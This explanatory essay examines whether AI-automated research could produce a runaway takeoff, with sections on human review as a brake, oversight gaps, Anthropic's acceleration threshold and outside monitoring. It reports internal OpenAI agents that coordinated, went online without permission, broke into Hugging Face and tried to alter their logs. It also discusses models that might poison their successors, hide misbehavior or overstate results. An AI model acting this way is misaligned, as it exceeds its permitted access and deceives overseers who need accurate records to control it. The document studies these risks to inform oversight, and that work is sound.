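If researchers now do in about a month what used to take them a year, and the models they build make them faster still, what Cotra calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But one would expect a doubled pace both early in a self-sustaining loop and in a weaker loop soon after capable agents arrive. In the growth law, a large addition of research labor speeds up progress immediately whatever the value of r, and only the later course of progress depends on whether r is above 1.

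Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gets a somewhat later date by extrapolating Anthropic's index of AI-led work. He calculates that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that the research might plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That assumes AI takes over the hardest tasks as quickly as the easier ones.

The cost of running agents could become a constraint before then. dprkay estimates from OpenAI's published graph that spending on AI by its heaviest users doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500 per researcher per day at customer prices. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, five more doublings would bring it to $24,000 a day. Labs can find cheaper ways to use agents, but dprkay thinks this may delay the problem by only a few months.

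The futurist Ramez Naam is much more skeptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The productivity gains reported or estimated at Anthropic would have to be only about twice as large to reach the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Tadepalli's central estimates already meet both of his conditions, though one only just. These estimates differ mostly because so little has been measured.

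Naam gave several reasons to expect no runaway acceleration, including sharply diminishing returns behind impressive AI statistics and the exponentially growing resources needed to keep up the present pace. He also suggested that AI may have to get better just to maintain that pace. Cotra likewise says that AI's help must keep growing as ideas get harder to find, but she takes this as a sign of how fast Anthropic's researchers must already be working. Both can be right, because a lab can need a very large speed-up and still get only a temporary gain from it.

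Another of his reasons was that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He published this in September 2026, about six weeks before METR's report. The internal models now provide evidence of acceleration at one company, but not of runaway acceleration.

Whether a graph appears to show an explosion also depends on its axes. As dprkay points out, a steady rise on the capability index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, so the same progress can look like a straight line or a steep curve. On METR's trend, task length doubles every 131 days, or grows about sevenfold in a year. If the index rose twice as fast and the relationship held, task length would grow nearly fiftyfold in a year. A straight line on the index therefore doesn't rule out very fast exponential progress. Nor does a steep curve of task lengths show that the doubling time is shrinking,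 as it would in a self-sustaining loop. The right test is whether the line on the index keeps bending upward. One bend in late 2025 is consistent with such a loop, but also with a single lasting improvement in how Anthropic trains its models.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. A model may improve its score on a task because someone has supplied an automatic signal of success, which stands in for human judgment. If people chose the signal and still decide when to replace it, they are part of the system that improves itself. This describes Anthropic in October 2026 well, since its staff, agents and chip purchases all contributed to the acceleration. The company may therefore be in a self-reinforcing loop even though its software alone is not.

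His other objection is that if people did leave, agents running on the same trained model would tend to converge on the same choices. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only noise. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did keep following approaches that had clearly failed, but the study covered only mid-2026 models on two research projects, so the result may not generalize. A lab could also mix models from different training runs or train agents to abandon bad ideas. It could have people set new directions for the agents from time to time, but then research would again have to wait for those people.

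## Does a human bottleneck make a takeoff safer?

Waiting for people slows AI research but may also make it safer. A lab that can't fit a year's work into a month has more time to notice that something has gone wrong. How much this helps depends on whether people use the time to check the work and how long competing labs are willing to wait for them.

### What very fast progress would threaten

Faster AI research would bring forward abilities useful for hacking or making biological weapons. AISI warns that progress could outpace efforts to measure these abilities, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every six months and spends two months testing each one. If research sped up tenfold and testing didn't, the lab would finish a new model every 18 days, and would have three more by the time it finished testing the first.

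AISI adds that the more of the work AI does, the more each generation of models shapes the next. A researcher who writes the training data and chooses the tests can correct a flaw in the current model, but a model that does both jobs may pass the flaw on. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues also consider a model with goals its developers didn't intend, which might deliberately "poison" the development of its successor.

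They describe a recent incident that makes this less hypothetical. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that agents can already cooperate to get around limits people have set, but weak evidence about whether they would sabotage a successor, because they weren't building a new model.

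Defenses may also speed up less than threats do. In biology, AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The gap may be smaller in cybersecurity, where AI could find flaws and repair them at a similar pace.

Chan and colleagues also worry about the balance of power. States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. A state whose military research suddenly accelerated might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might act first. Automating government work would also let someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

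This reasoning concerns a situation that hasn't occurred, and the paper gives reasons it might turn out better. AI could surpass people at mathematics and hacking long before it surpasses them at everything else, which would give society more time. Scientific experiments and supply chains would still take time, and AI could speed up safety research too. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) doubt that safety research would keep pace, because safety is harder to measure than capabilities. For example, a model that hides its misbehavior can appear to have improved.

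### A brake and a checkpoint

Human-run stages could reduce these dangers by slowing the takeoff. In the 20-day research cycle, people spend six days choosing, interpreting and reviewing. If they still need those six days, the cycle can't become more than 3.3 times faster, even if coding and experiments take no time. A lab could pursue many ideas at once, but each would still need six days of someone's attention.

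Human researchers could also act as a checkpoint, because a person who has to read a result before the lab acts on it may see that it is wrong. There is some evidence for this. Researchers who reviewed AI agents' work on the researchers' own unpublished questions rejected both results, and the models in Epoch AI's test of invention overstated what they had achieved. But these are small studies of ordinary errors, so they don't show how often a reviewer would catch an AI that was trying to hide something.

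A bottleneck can slow research without adding any oversight. When research waits for chips, progress slows but nobody learns more about the work. When a reviewer approves a change without reading it properly, the lab loses a little time and gains almost no protection. This happened to some extent at the software company that He and colleagues followed, where reviewers approved many more changes without commenting on them. Those approvals would still have satisfied a rule that a person must approve every change.

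The brake also has a cost, since it delays medical cures and other benefits along with the dangers.

### Why a lab would want to remove it

Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, partly because this would give them a major competitive edge. A company gains most by automating its slowest stage, and this gain grows as the other stages speed up. The table applies this to the 20-day cycle. The last row assumes that AI also chooses experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as people do, as Claude Opus 5.5 did on small problems in TasteVal.

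| Progress elsewhere in the cycle | Days with human-run stages | Days if those stages take no time | Gain from removing the wait for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 20 | 14 | 1.4 times |
| Coding takes no time | 12 | 6 | 2 times |
| Coding takes no time and experiments are more efficient | 8.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 times |

Keeping the same six days of human work therefore slows a lab by a larger factor as AI improves. A lab that kept people in place until late and then removed them would more than triple its pace at once. That could be more dangerous than a gradual change, because everyone else would have less warning.

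Human review is often the slow stage. The records from He and colleagues' company and from public GitHub projects suggest that developers under this kind of pressure review less. But a team can often test such code automatically and undo a bad change. There is no comparable public evidence that a leading lab has stopped having people approve its large training runs or judge its main research results. The prediction that competition will eventually push labs to drop these checks is an inference.

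Labs also have commercial reasons to keep people involved. An unnoticed mistake can ruin a months-long training run, so a lab will pay for review that prevents it. It has less to gain from checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because most of the harm would fall on others. Competition would therefore probably weaken safety checks sooner than quality checks, though no published data separate the two.

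Chan, Padarath and colleagues frame the problem as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. Automation could narrow the gap, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to check results, and agents leave far more detailed records than people do. A lab can also monitor agents continuously, which human employees would not accept.

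But automation could also widen it. A lab with fewer researchers has fewer people to check work, and those who stop working with the code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot errors. Agents also produce more work to review. If progress is faster, each decision to train a new model matters more, because the next model may be a bigger jump in capability. And a company that could afford good oversight may still skip it to save money or time, or use the hours it gains to make models more capable.

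Some of those hours seem to go to oversight, since the growing meta-work at Anthropic includes monitoring agents. But the company's workforce study doesn't show how much of that monitoring was for safety rather than to get the agents to finish their tasks.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. Days later, the company published metrics that could support such a slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). They include the index of AI-led research and measures of how agents are overseen and how computing power is divided.

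The oversight measure concerns how well Anthropic can oversee what agents do on its systems and intervene. This is hard because an agent can hand dozens of tasks to other agents. According to Wheatley, the worry is that AI will move from collaborating with people to making consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The two categories may overlap, because agents also do safety research. A low share of compute doesn't necessarily mean little safety effort, since reading an agent's records takes far less compute than training a model. The trend in these shares would be most informative. If the safety share fell while the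 share for AI-driven research rose quickly, checking would probably be falling behind the research.

If the 12 percent figure is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and Anthropic divides its budget sensibly, Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that one more point on the Epoch index would increase research by only about 2 to 4 percent. This is well below their 15 percent threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop. Counting staff salaries would lower the estimate, while any growth in the share since July would raise it.

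Such figures would make it possible to reserve some compute for safety work and to cap the share available to AI research agents, both of which Anthropic discussed. The company also plans to bring in outside evaluators and wants them to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Without their checks, the public would have to rely on Anthropic for both the figures and the categories behind them.

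### A threshold for acceleration

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company meets the threshold for AI-driven acceleration once it observes or expects a doubling of its earlier pace, even without full automation.

A threshold of this kind addresses METR's (2026) objection that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration while people were still doing some of the research. METR also found the staff survey behind the report too small and too loosely worded to support its conclusion, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report.

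The public version of the August report put the speed-up from AI at less than two, although the company's private estimate was just below two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR is right that the public wording understated the acceleration. The uncertainty about the true speed-up was far larger than the gap between Anthropic's estimate and a twofold speed-up, so readers told only that it was below twofold would have been too reassured.

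In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's newly published assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

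The policy allows either basis, and acting on an expectation can warn people before the acceleration arrives. But outsiders can't check an expectation as easily as a measurement, and it is unclear from the statement whether Anthropic agrees that AI had already doubled the company's pace. If METR's estimate is right, the doubling happened while people were still closely involved in most of the company's research. Human-run stages may prevent a hundredfold speed-up, but they evidently still allow one large enough to worry Anthropic.

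A threshold also has to trigger some action. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* argues that labs should have external oversight and strong information security in place by the time such warning signs appear, because an acceleration might come just as very dangerous capabilities emerge and older methods of keeping AI under control stop working.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. Once a lab exceeds a threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that activity. The lab could use these resources to make automated research safer and society more resilient, or to help more people use existing AI. This would cost a company less than stopping, since it could still make use of its chips and staff. However, someone would have to verify that the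 lab had moved them.

### What outsiders can watch or limit

How easily someone outside a lab can slow a takeoff depends partly on which bottleneck is holding it back.

| What limits progress | What outsiders could ask for | How they could limit it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | AI's role in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, defects that reviewers missed | Require a person to approve certain decisions | People may approve without checking |
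| Research compute | Shares used for experiments, AI agents and safety | Cap the total or the agents' share | Better software does more with the same chips |
| Software efficiency | How fast algorithms improve | Few direct ways | Improvements are easy to hide |

Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Chips are physical, a few companies make most of the advanced ones, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. What a lab does with its chips is harder to verify, because the same chip can switch between running experiments and serving customers within a day. A fixed cap on compute would also limit research less over time as software became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the same chips would do the work of nine times as many after two years.

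Software efficiency is the hardest of the three to observe. To tell whether a software-only takeoff had begun, outsiders would need the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment. Mowshowitz thinks the US Congress should demand the full report.

To measure human review, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies start by recording how they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time and what agents are allowed to do. Checking past work for defects that reviewers missed takes the most effort, but it comes closest to showing whether review works. They recommend using several measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while people find more defects in its output, that is a much stronger warning than either change alone.

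Some of these figures are too sensitive to publish. The same paper suggests that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals, and include incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. Independent researchers could estimate research headcounts and how compute is divided from public sources.

In a September paper, Chan and colleagues find that existing mandatory reporting either doesn't adequately cover AI used for research inside a company or doesn't specify what to measure. They want companies to report how they decide to give research agents a larger internal role, because companies use new models themselves before releasing them and could automate much of their research before anyone outside knew.

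Capping the share of compute that runs research agents could also protect human review, because it would limit how much work people have to check.
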